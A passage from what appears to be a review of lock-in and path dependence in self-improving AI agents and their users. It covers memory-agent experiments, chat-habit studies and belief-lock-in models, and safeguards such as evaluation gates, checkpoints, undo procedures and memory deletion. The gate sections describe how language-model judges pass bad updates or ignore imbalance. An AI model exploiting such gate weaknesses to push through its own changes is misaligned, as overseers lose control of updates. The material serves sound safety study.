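Three language models made this comparison five times for each pair. A task counted as helpful or harmful to another if at least two of the models agreed on the direction, which they did for about 85% of the pairs. The labels also held when several examples were used together. On BigCodeBench, 3 to 12 helpful examples raised the score on the target task by 9 to 14 points on average, and the same numbers of harmful ones lowered it by 10 to 16.

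Each test sequence begins with the probe task, before the agent has any experience. The agent then does five tasks that help with the probe and repeats the probe to set a reference score. Next, it works through 100 more tasks, repeating the probe after every 6 to 12 of them. In a helpful history, 70% of these tasks help with the probe, and in a harmful one, 70% hurt performance on it. The agent saves nothing from the probe itself, so any change in its score must come from the other tasks or from chance.

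Yang and colleagues ran eight agents on 50 sequences of each type, five times per sequence, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each agent's average success rate over all BigCodeBench tasks and that of the same model without memory.

| Agent | What it keeps | Helpful histories | Harmful histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Past records, found by similarity | −0.2 | −0.3 |
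| HippoRAG-v2 | Past records | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Clin | Rules about cause and effect | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| AWM | Workflows | −4.6 | −5.7 |
| SimpleMem | Condensed guidance | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| MemRL | Records rated by usefulness | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| AutoSkill | Reusable skills | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| SkillClaw | Reusable skills | +0.6 | +1.8 |

The two columns are similar because "harmful" describes the effect on the probe, not the other tasks. Half the agents did worse than the model without memory. AWM, the one method in both studies, had the largest losses, about as large as its losses on shuffled WebArena tasks. The best method also varied by type of task. AutoSkill did best on programming but did worse than the model without memory on tool use, where Clin did best.

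### How early gains wear away

The five helpful tasks at the start did not protect the agents for long. Over the first twelve appearances of the probe on BigCodeBench, five of the eight agents drifted below their reference score, even though most of their later experience was helpful. Only HippoRAG-v2 and SimpleMem stayed clearly above it, by 5.2 and 2.0 points. In harmful histories, all eight ended below the reference, with BGE-M3 RAG losing 14.3 points and AutoSkill only 0.8.

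This counts against lock-in of good early experience. The changes were much smaller on WildToolBench. Every agent there stayed within about five points of its reference, and harmful histories were not always worse than helpful ones. The one-example gains may predict less about long tool-use tasks, in which the agent handles several requests in a row.

### Switching between helpful and harmful tasks

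A shorter experiment on BigCodeBench tested what happens when the type of experience changes. The agent attempted the probe three times, with one block of five tasks before the second attempt and another before the third. Each block was either all helpful or all harmful. Yang and colleagues ran every combination on 30 matched sequences, again five times each.

A helpful first block improved all eight agents. A harmful first block lowered the scores of four agents, with the largest drop, 14.7 points, for BGE-M3 RAG, while the other four still improved. Seven of the eight agents recovered when a helpful block followed a harmful one, and five lost part of their gain when the order was reversed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the most recent block has the most influence, a recency effect.

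The counts of seven and five alone don't establish recency. Suppose a helpful block always adds 10 points and a harmful one always takes away 10. An agent would then recover after one switch and lose its gain after the other, but finish with the same score both times. Recency requires a higher final score when the helpful block comes last. There is also no obvious reason to expect recency in some of the agents. BGE-M3 RAG searches by similarity and ignores the age of its records, so after either switch it chooses from five helpful records and five harmful ones.

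The experiment shows that five bad tasks rarely prevent an agent from benefiting from five good ones, which is evidence against lock-in, at least at this scale. An agent that has saved hundreds of harmful records, or copied one mistake into many of them, might need far more than five good tasks to recover.

### Filtering memories before use

Yang and colleagues also tried to limit the harm without changing what the agent stores. In Selective Experience Use, a language model compares the retrieved memories with the current task just before the agent starts. It passes them on unchanged, replaces them with a short summary of the useful parts, or discards them. This affects only the current task, so any early mistakes stay in the store.

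They tested the filter with HippoRAG-v2, AWM and AutoSkill on both benchmarks and both types of history. Forgetting, the average shortfall below the reference score, decreased in all 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 16.8 points. The reductions were largest for HippoRAG-v2 and AWM in harmful programming histories. In those two cases, the reduction was greater than each agent's average forgetting in the main experiment, so the 20 sequences used here must have been unusually bad.

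An agent that never used its memory would have nothing to forget, so less forgetting could just mean less use of memory. But the probe's average improvement over its first score also increased in 10 of the 12 comparisons, which suggests that the filter kept much of what was useful. The filter raised AWM's overall success on programming tasks by 2.9 points in helpful histories and 4.8 in harmful ones. AutoSkill, which already selects what it uses, lost 2.2 and 3.3 points respectively.

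### What the two studies leave open

Both studies' findings can be true, although they seem to conflict. Ye and colleagues describe early accidents that compound, and Yang and colleagues describe agents that follow their latest experience. An early mistake in an agent's notes can spread to related tasks and still be overridden when enough better notes on the same subject arrive. The Salesforce agents had no steady supply of better notes, because their later notes came from the same model and reflected the same mistake about what the agent could do.

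Neither study isolates lock-in. The shuffles didn't present later evidence that contradicted earlier lessons, and two shuffles are too few to show which features of an order hurt performance. The switching experiment supplies contrary evidence, but in blocks of only five tasks. Each study also relies mainly on one model, though Ye and colleagues' smaller checks on WebArena suggest that the order effect is not limited to GPT-5-mini. In the first shuffled order, ReasoningBank scored 3.6 points below the memory-free agent with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.0 point below it with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

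A later benchmark comes closer to testing for lock-in. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents traded in a simulated market and wrote down what they learned from each of five episodes. Their score was based on profit, with penalties for breaking risk limits. The ranking of three methods changed completely when the same five episodes came in a different order. A method called SkillOpt beat the agent without memory by 5.6 points in the original order but trailed it by 3.9 in reverse. SkillBoost trailed that agent by 0.2 points in the original order and beat it by 5.9 in reverse. In a third order, a simpler memory method did best. When Lin and colleagues tested one trained SkillBoost agent 50 times on a similar episode, its lead had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so randomness during testing probably doesn't explain such large swings, though randomness during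 learning might.

In another part of the benchmark, the market follows one rule for three episodes and a different one for the next two. No method adapted reliably. SkillBoost led the agent without memory by 0.4 points after one episode under the new rule, but had no lead after two. Two episodes provide too little evidence against the old rule for slow adaptation to count as lock-in.

One of SkillBoost's safeguards could produce early lock-in. Before SkillBoost saves new trading instructions, it tests them on past episodes and rejects them unless fewer than 25% of the results get worse. In one case, it had three episodes from before the change and one from after. A set of instructions improved the result on the new episode by 12.1 points but made one of the old results worse. That was exactly 25% of the results, so SkillBoost rejected the instructions. It had not yet saved any instructions,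 so the early episodes alone kept it from adopting better ones. If the new instructions had made all three old results worse, and SkillBoost kept every past episode as a test, it could not have accepted them until it had ten episodes from after the change.

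## Users and models that shape each other's habits

People who use a deployed model form habits that affect much of what they ask it. Suppose a new user starts with short commands and gets acceptable answers. The user keeps writing short commands and never finds out how the model handles a detailed description of a problem. If the developer trains the next version on these conversations, the training data will include many short commands and little else. Users' early experiences could then shape the product even if training gave all the data equal weight.

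*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how users and models can start to shape each other's habits within one conversation. People change their prompts in response to the answers they get, so an initial experience can affect the rest of the exchange. Dehghani, a researcher quoted by USC Dornsife, describes how the loop continues as models' outputs become part of the shared knowledge that developers use to train the next generation.

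### Early habits in 140,000 chat sessions

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) looks for such habits in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT's models. Users had these conversations on a public site between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share them. The study covers 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users, but most of the tests use only the 2,032 regular users, who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days.

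Zhu and colleagues examined the first prompt of each session and separated what people asked for from how they asked. In "Please write a Python program", for example, "please" belongs to the phrasing and the rest is the request. They converted each part into a vector and used the cosine distance between vectors to measure how much two prompts differed.

Regular users kept bringing new kinds of request but soon stopped trying new phrasings. After i sessions, the average numbers were:

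kinds of request ≈ 0.645 × i + 0.898

kinds of phrasing ≈ 1.004 × ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

By the 20th session, a user would have made about 14 kinds of request but used only 3.5 kinds of phrasing. Each user's consecutive prompts also became more alike, a trend that almost vanished when Zhu and colleagues shuffled each user's sessions. But different users did not settle on the same phrasing. The average distance between their prompts stayed at about 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one user's consecutive prompts.

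To see whether early attempts predict later ones, Zhu and colleagues chose 13 words and phrases and checked who had used each one in their first five sessions. The table shows how often some of these terms appeared in later prompts.

| Text in the prompt | Later use by people who used it early | Later use by everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | 29% | 2.5% | 11.5 |
| can you | 23% | 2.0% | 11.5 |
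| help | 17% | 1.0% | 16.3 |
| you | 26% | 4.3% | 6.1 |
| the letter b (for comparison) | 9.7% | 4.3% | 2.2 |

Across all 13, the ratio ranged from 5.7 to 49.4.

### Habit or personality

Early use clearly predicts later use, but it may not cause it. Some people say "please" to everyone and would say it to a chatbot whatever happened in their first sessions.

A hypothetical population shows how much this could explain. Suppose 10% of users say "please" in half of their prompts, everyone else says it in 2%, and nobody's early sessions influence their later ones. About 18% of users would say it at least once in their first five sessions. Those users would say it in 27% of later prompts, compared with 2.2% for the others, a ratio of 12.5. The real figures are close to these: 17% of regular users said "please" early, and the ratio was 11.5.

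Zhu and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with a regression that gives each user a personal baseline. People who used a word early still had 13 to 242 times the odds of using it later. But the regression assumes that users' baselines are unrelated to whether they used the word early, even though habitually polite people are the most likely to say "please" in their first five sessions. The higher odds could therefore reflect lasting differences between people rather than an effect of early use. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that chat logs can't establish cause. A company could test for a causal effect by showing new users randomly chosen example prompts and checking whether they keep using the phrasing.

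The same problem affects the finding on how long people stay. Each increase of 0.01 in the average distance between a user's first few phrasings went with about 5% to 6% more days of use. Trying different approaches might make people stay, but people with many uses for a chatbot might both vary their prompts and keep coming back.

### What loosens a habit

A new model may disrupt old habits. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 on the site and then tried GPT-4. Their last few GPT-3.5 phrasings were nearly identical to one another, but their first GPT-4 phrasings differed from those by about as much as a new user's early attempts differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as renewed exploration. However, the test compared the GPT-4 phrasings with the older ones and not with each other, so people may instead have switched from one fixed phrasing to another.

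How far people depart from their usual phrasing also depends on the task. They departed furthest when seeking emotional support, nearly twice as far as in a random selection of their sessions. When asking for ideas and plans, they departed only about 10% further than in a random selection.

Prompting has also changed over a longer period. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from spelling out the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. The habits of users as a group can therefore change, although new users with different habits could produce the same shift even if no existing user changed theirs.

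### When reliance changes skill

Early reliance on AI could have a more serious effect than a habit of phrasing, because people who hand over their work get less practice at it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this with two quantities. A person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates to AI. They change at these rates:

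change in θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_AI)²]

Practice raises a person's skill, which decays at a speed set by Δ when they delegate to the AI. Delegation grows when the AI outperforms the person and shrinks when the person does better, at a speed set by κ.

If p, the rate at which a person delegates, could not change, everyone with the same p would end up with the same skill, whatever skill they started with. When p adapts, there are two stable outcomes. The person either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or loses all skill and delegates everything.

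Huang and Vishnoi's main illustrations use an AI with a skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2. With these values, the dividing line between gaining and losing skill is at p = 1/3 for a person who starts out as skilled as the AI. Someone who starts by delegating 30% of tasks becomes fully skilled, while someone who starts at 40% eventually loses all skill. If delegation stayed fixed at those levels, their skill would settle at 0.54 and 0.43, so most of the gap comes from the feedback.

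A better AI makes people more likely to end up unskilled. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the person who starts with a skill of 0.5 and delegates 30% of tasks also ends up with no skill, because the AI outperforms them from the start, which encourages them to delegate more before practice can close the gap.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that delegation eventually leads to worse results than never using AI for anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI. This result depends heavily on the assumption that practice alone leads to perfect skill. The main model also assumes that people learn nothing from the AI's work and decide how much to rely on it based only on current results. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI, the worse outcome left them with some skill, but there were still two outcomes. They have not fitted the model to data on real people.

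The unskilled outcome is an unusual kind of lock-in because the person is following the evidence. By then the AI does perform better than they do, so each comparison supports further delegation. In the model, taking the AI away would restore the person's skill, but recovery from a low level would be slow.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

So far, each person's habits could develop separately. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider whether a shared model could lead a whole population to the same mistake. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and hypothesize that feedback between people and AI will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change. Their hypothesis is narrower than lock-in as a lasting early influence, which could equally preserve a true belief or a harmless preference.

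Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. It repeats three steps:

1. Each person takes a new measurement, which contains random error, and averages it with their own earlier measurements.
2. The AI combines everyone's latest estimates, counting each person's stated confidence at a fraction λ₁ of its value.
3. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, counting its stated confidence at a fraction λ₂.

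Here confidence means precision, or one divided by the variance. The precisions of independent sources add when someone combines them. But the person's views and the AI's estimate aren't independent, because the estimate already includes the person's earlier views. The person counts those views again and reports the result to the AI, which passes it back to everyone.

The outcome depends on whether

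(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

At or below this threshold, the estimates converge on the truth. Above it, repeated counting makes confidence grow exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

With 100 people, the threshold is reached when both fractions are 0.1. If both are 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, and each pair of rounds has 1.21 times as much influence as the next pair. The first ten rounds therefore keep about 61% of the total influence, however many rounds follow. This greater influence of early rounds is primacy, and it is also lock-in because later measurements can never outweigh the early ones.

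However, a "false" belief in this model may be only slightly wrong. In the same example, the group's final estimate would typically be off by about 2% of the error in a single measurement, because even the early rounds average out many independent errors. A mistake that most people share at the start is a greater danger, since later evidence could not fully correct it.

Qiu and colleagues call the trust condition relatively weak, but note that people tend to place less trust in each member of a larger group. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the condition would become λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's estimate more than their own, however many users it had. Fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on users would also work against lock-in.

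### A simulated population

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with different views on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority, which read everyone's opinions and issued a combined statement. The simulated people read the statement and revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust it.

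On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the 0-to-1 scale. In the run about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

This result supports the idea that a shared adviser can reduce the variety of opinions. It doesn't test lock-in, because the simulated people received no new evidence that could have changed their minds, a gap Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Repeated averaging also doesn't easily explain the move from the middle to an extreme, which may reflect the biases of the one language model used for every role.

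Groups that include people may behave differently from groups made up only of AI systems. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants revised one another's stories. The AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

### WildChat before and after new versions

Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real user conversations from WildChat. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader groups above them. Their main measure of diversity depends on the size of the smallest group that contains both concepts in a random pair. It is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. If the tree held a million concepts and every pair's smallest shared group contained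 1,000, the score would be 0.5. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

Diversity did not fall consistently over time. On the main measure, it declined among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of either model. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. The results for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch were weak, with a significant fall on only two of six measures. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed a fall after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the evidence partially supports their hypothesis.

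A change in who uses the site could explain some of the falls. If a new version attracts programmers and drives away people who want to discuss politics, the mix of concepts changes even if nobody's beliefs do. The analysis of active users partly addresses this by following the same people, but its results are less certain. The same people might also bring different tasks to a new version, or stop raising moral questions if it answers them more cautiously.

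Even if the new versions had a real effect, that wouldn't establish the full loop. Qiu and colleagues assume that the new versions learned from recent human data and that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general. They did not trace any idea from users into training and back to users. They recommend randomised experiments, such as one using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### Does variety fall elsewhere, and does it return?

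Experiments provide better evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Access to the ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies and found a small overall increase in similarity. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an increase of about a third of a standard deviation.

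Switching to another chatbot may not restore much variety. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 22 chatbots and 102 people did the same creative tasks. The chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

Evidence from online platforms is less reliable, partly because common measures of similarity also respond to text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' Reddit comments had become more alike after ChatGPT's release. When they replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any real change in content, 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals remained. Answers on two technical sites also seemed to become more alike, but only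 because they had grown longer.

Liu and Shu found no such change on Reddit or the technical sites after correcting for length. Doshi and Hauser's result still held after their checks. The distances Zhu and colleagues measured between phrasings could have a similar problem if users' phrasings became shorter with experience, but their counts of particular words would not.

A forum's population can also change quickly. In Reddit's conservative forum, people who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments, so comparing the forum before and after that date means comparing largely different people.

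Few studies have tested whether variety returns when people stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students worked on creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for seven days, with a follow-up a month later. The ChatGPT group's creative advantage disappeared once they lost access, but their ideas remained more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect, but they had only a few studies to draw on.

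None of these experiments retrained a model on what people wrote. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated that step with 100 authors who shared a model. Diversity fell and then levelled off, and it fell faster and further when the model learned from the authors' text. Adapting the model to each author raised final diversity from 0.057 with no personalisation to 0.171 at the maximum.

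Personalisation may preserve differences between people while narrowing what each person sees. *MemBubble* (2026) examines how an assistant's memory of a user can reduce the variety of its answers to open-ended questions. Its tests used fixed conversation histories, so they can't show whether variety falls further as the user responds and the memory changes.

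## Warm-up periods, resets and the rules for systems that keep learning

Suppose a company that sells bookkeeping software launches an agent to answer customers' questions. The agent keeps closed tickets as examples, writes notes on what it has learned and edits its own instructions. The company also retrains the agent's weights every month on customers' ratings. In the first week, a customer asks how to cancel an invoice they have already sent, and the agent tells them to delete it. The right answer is to issue a credit note, because deleting the invoice leaves a gap in the tax records. The customer doesn't notice the mistake, rates the answer highly and closes the ticket, so the agent saves the wrong advice as an example.

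The company has several chances to stop this mistake from lasting.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Cause of lock-in it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up period | In the first weeks after launch | Chance events when there is little data |
| Delay before notes take effect | After the agent writes a note | Early errors that later answers copy |
| Evaluation gate | Before each update | Harmful updates, including those that come from a feedback loop |
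| Saved checkpoints | After a bad update | Harmful changes that further learning doesn't correct |
| Expiry of old memories | Some months after the agent saves a record | Outdated or mistaken records that stay in use |
| Partial or full reset | When the agent stops improving | Notes or weights that early experience has shaped too heavily |

### A warm-up with the wrong customers

During a warm-up period, the agent answers customers but the company withholds, limits or reviews its updates. If the company waits four weeks and collects 2,000 tickets, no single ticket has much effect on the first update. A large stock of neutral starting data makes an urn model less sensitive to early luck in the same way. However, the agent repeats its launch-day faults for those four weeks, and any review takes staff time.

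There is indirect evidence that waiting helps. The simulated robot that trained heavily on its first hundred observations never recovered, while a fresh agent that started with a full buffer of experience learned well. But that experiment didn't involve customers, who can make a warm-up fail.

Suppose the company first offers the agent to its keenest customers, of whom 90% are accountants and 10% are shop owners. Short answers are preferred by 90% of the accountants but only 20% of the shop owners. From one ticket per customer, the company estimates that 83% prefer short answers, with a margin of error of less than two percentage points. After the full launch, shop owners make up 80% of customers, and the true figure is 34%. A longer warm-up with the same mix of customers would shrink the margin of error but leave the estimate near 83%.

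The company could correct for this by weighting each group by its expected share of the total. That would lower the estimate to about 34%, but with a margin of error of more than four points, because only 200 of the tickets came from shop owners. If no shop owners had taken part, the company would have no tickets from them to reweight.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes several ways developers already test new versions on real users. In a private preview, selected organisations get early access, so their feedback reflects their own specialised needs. A/B tests on randomly chosen users give a more representative sample, unless people have to opt in. A random sample of existing customers can still differ from the customers who arrive a year later.

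### Holding notes back

The company could also hold each new note for two weeks before the agent can use it. If 60% of customers who get bad invoice advice complain within that time, staff can remove 60% of the bad notes before they affect anyone else. The other 40% take effect two weeks late and do as much harm as before. Good notes are delayed too, so when the software's menus change, the agent keeps giving old directions for two weeks.

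A delay helps only if some evidence about the note arrives while the agent isn't using it. Some of the records that harmed Xiong and colleagues' agents had passed a strict check on entry, and their faults showed up only in later tasks that used them as examples, so waiting would not have exposed them. The company could test the note during the delay by having the agent draft two answers to each ticket, one with the note and one without, and sending only the one without. That roughly doubles the cost of each answer during the delay.

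### Gates that approve everything

An evaluation gate tests each proposed update and blocks it if the results are poor. The gate is often another language model acting as a judge. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, examined the gates on a commercial platform for self-improving agents, run by their employer, Uniphore. They measure a gate's strength by its agreement with a trusted check, using the Matthews correlation:

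strength = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP are the good results that the gate passes, TN the bad results it rejects, FP the bad results it passes, and FN the good results it rejects. A perfect gate scores 1, and a gate that always gives the same verdict scores 0. Plain accuracy can be high even for a gate that always gives the same verdict. If 90% of proposed updates are good, a gate that approves everything is 90% accurate.

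Wang and Qi tested a language-model judge on 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench. They compared its verdicts with those of a trusted program that mostly checked the final state of the airline's database. The judge passed 30 good attempts and 4 bad ones, and rejected 38 bad attempts and 8 good ones, which gives a strength of 0.70. All four bad attempts it passed were at the same task, so a gate like this could let one kind of mistake through every time.

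The platform had a gate that was meant to score the variety of a training set before a model was retrained, and to mark down sets dominated by a few tasks. Such a check could stop a handful of early customers from dominating an update, but this one had failed without anyone noticing. It returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was. Of 37 configurations of judge and instructions, nine were completely insensitive to the imbalance. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, and both larger models were sensitive to the imbalance when given the same inputs.

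Two changes helped. The first was a test that removes the information the gate is meant to use and checks whether the score changes. The second was a rule in the judge's instructions that capped the score at 0.10 if a single task supplied more than half of the set. The judge followed this rule in all 30 runs, whereas the original wording never produced a score that low on the same inputs.

Wang and Qi couldn't confirm the seemingly obvious idea that a weak gate leads to worse agents. When they weakened a perfect gate step by step, the chosen updates became up to 6.7 percentage points worse on the airline tasks, but with only 20 test tasks, this trend could easily be chance. They estimate that a clear answer would take about 220 tasks. They saw no trend on the retail tasks, but the candidate updates there were nearly identical.

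A gate can itself cause lock-in if its tests come from the agent's first weeks. This happened to the trading agent that rejected better instructions because they lowered its result on one early episode. The bookkeeping company would therefore need to keep adding recent tickets to its tests and removing old ones.

### Clinical agents that got worse

Repeated self-improvement can go wrong even when the data never change. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital with Pythia, a program that looks for symptoms in doctors' notes and rewrites its own prompt to improve. In each round, Pythia classifies 200 notes, some of its agents explain the errors, and others use the explanations to revise the prompt. Another 200 notes are used to test whether the revision works on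 new cases.

The table shows F1 scores on the second set of notes. F1 combines the share of true cases the program finds with the share of its positive classifications that are correct, and it runs from 0 to 1.

| Symptom | Notes with the symptom | Round 1 | Round 7 | Best of the seven rounds | Best result with a guiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog after Covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
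| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The scores for all three symptoms were lower after seven rounds than after one. For brain fog, the program swung between finding every case and finding none. In two rounds it found none and was still at least 95% accurate, because 97% of the notes didn't mention the symptom. Cagan and colleagues conclude that performance declines more for rarer symptoms, but the score for shortness of breath, the most common of the three, fell more than the score for chest pain. Each set had only about six brain-fog notes, so one or two difficult notes could account for much of the swing.

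They tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that monitored the scores and told the program to change direction whenever the scores failed to improve. For brain fog, this raised the score on the first set of notes to 0.47 but lowered it to zero on the second, a clear case of overfitting. The second was a selector agent, which prevented the collapse by waiting until all seven rounds were over and keeping the prompt that had scored best on the first set.

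Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) advises developers to let such a process run and then pick the best outcome rather than try to steer it, but the results support a more modest conclusion. The selector chose round 1 for all three symptoms, so its benefit came entirely from discarding the six later rounds. It also passed over the second brain-fog prompt, which would have scored 0.44. The guiding agent did as well as the selector on shortness of breath. The reported 331% improvement over an expert word list for brain fog is less impressive than it sounds because the word list flagged every note.

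Since Pythia worked on the same notes in every round, early users can't have caused this decline. But the bookkeeping company faces the same risk with rare questions. If 3% of its tickets report fraud, an update that makes the agent miss all of them could still pass a gate based only on overall accuracy. The company should score rare and serious tickets separately, and it needs enough of them to tell a real decline from noise.

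### What a saved copy restores

If a bad update gets through the gate, the company can restore an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Wang and Qi tested how completely restoring a saved copy undoes changes to an agent's prompt. After they changed the prompt and then restored it, the agent gave the same result as it originally had on 95% of tasks. Agreement was also 95% when they reran an unchanged agent, because both the agent and its simulated customers behave partly at random.

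When there was no saved copy and the system had to write a new prompt to undo the change, agreement fell 16 percentage points below what chance variation alone would produce. The gate rejected all three attempted repairs. A saved copy of the old version is therefore far more useful than a system's ability to reconstruct it.

Restoring the agent doesn't help the customers it has already served. While the tested changes were live, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, improving some and worsening others. In the bookkeeping example, customers who deleted their invoices still have gaps in their records. The company has to restore the memory bank along with the weights and instructions, or the agent will find the bad tickets again and copy them.

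Wang and Qi propose that a platform should let an agent change itself without human approval only if the platform keeps the old version and has measured the strength of its gate. Under this rule, agents on their platform can edit their prompts, tools and skills automatically, but a person must approve changes to the weights. They didn't test changes to the weights, and they found no minimum gate strength that would suit every platform.

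### Removing one early change

If the company discovers in December that an instruction from March is harmful, going back to an earlier checkpoint would erase nine months of improvements, so it will want to remove only that instruction. But an undo procedure that worked in March may fail, because the agent's surroundings will have changed by December.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can write reliable undo procedures for its own changes. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, it must have recorded the old value to restore it. If there was no time limit before the change, the undo procedure must delete the setting. Changes to a sequence are harder to undo because the order matters too. For example, if the agent inserts a new filter at the start of a chain, the undo procedure must also restore the old order.

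EvoUndo applies each change and its undo procedure to many versions of the surrounding software, then checks whether everything is back as it was. In the main experiment, 40 of these versions were hidden from the model in two groups of 20, and an undo procedure had to work on at least 19 in each group to pass. The open model gpt-oss-120b attempted 600 tasks and produced a useful change in 478 of them. The undo procedure failed in 197 of those cases (41%).

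Sah and colleagues then gave the model up to four attempts to repair each failed procedure without altering the useful change. Ordinary repair, in which the model reads an error report and tries again, fixed none of the 197. Writing new procedures without a report fixed 6. The failure of ordinary repair was a surprise, because the same kind of report had helped the model fix 114 of 120 procedures that the researchers had broken on purpose.

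The main obstacle was the set of commands the model could use. The original commands could restore settings, prompts, tools and request routing. An extended set also covered filter chains, files, network connections and listeners (small programs that wait for an event), and let the model specify the order of the steps. The table shows how many of the 197 failures the model repaired.

| Error report | Original commands | Extended commands |
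|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0 | 180 |
| Detailed, with the exact location of each fault | 38 | 167 |

A search program with privileged information could solve only 48 of the 197 failures with the original commands, so prompting was unlikely to help with most of them. The detailed report helped with the original commands but seemed to hinder the model with the extended ones. Sah and colleagues did not see this hindrance when they repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3.8-27B.

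The repair rate of 91% may be optimistic. On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues let the model test its procedures on 20 software versions instead of 2. This reduced the share of wrongly accepted procedures from 16.8% to zero, but the share of successful repairs also fell, from 49.7% to 35.0%.

In EvoUndo's own tests, a simpler method did better: saving a snapshot of only the parts of the software that a change affects. When later changes had affected other parts, snapshots undid the original change in all 300 tasks and EvoUndo in 243. When later changes had affected the same part, snapshots succeeded in 159 tasks and EvoUndo in 131, and EvoUndo succeeded in none where snapshots failed. The same-part result matters most for an early change, because the longer a change has been in place, the more likely it is that later changes have built on it. Even snapshots failed in nearly half of those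 tasks, and neither method can recall a sent email or reverse a payment.

### Expiry and the copies it misses

The company might instead delete every saved ticket after a fixed time. This removes advice about old versions of the software, but it also removes correct answers to questions that come up once a year, such as how to close the accounts.

Expiry offers limited protection against copied mistakes. Suppose the store holds the latest 1,000 tickets and the agent answers each new one by copying a saved ticket at random. Each saved ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being copied for each new answer and stays in the store for 1,000 answers, so on average it is copied once before it expires. The bad invoice advice disappears on schedule, but on average one copy replaces it, so expiry alone doesn't reduce the expected number of wrong tickets.

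A modest check on new records changes this. If staff catch half of the wrong copies before the agent saves them, each wrong ticket leaves half a copy on average, and the expected number falls to an eighth after three generations. Xiong and colleagues likewise got their best results on health records by combining strict selection with deletion.

### Deleted notes that survive in summaries

Staff who find the bad ticket can delete it, but the agent may already have used it to write something else. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent can still reveal after such a deletion. They gave an agent a made-up secret code, let the software summarize its records, and then deleted the record containing the code. A second agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. When asked for the code directly, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave it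 correctly in about two thirds of cases, while the agents that had never received it always failed.

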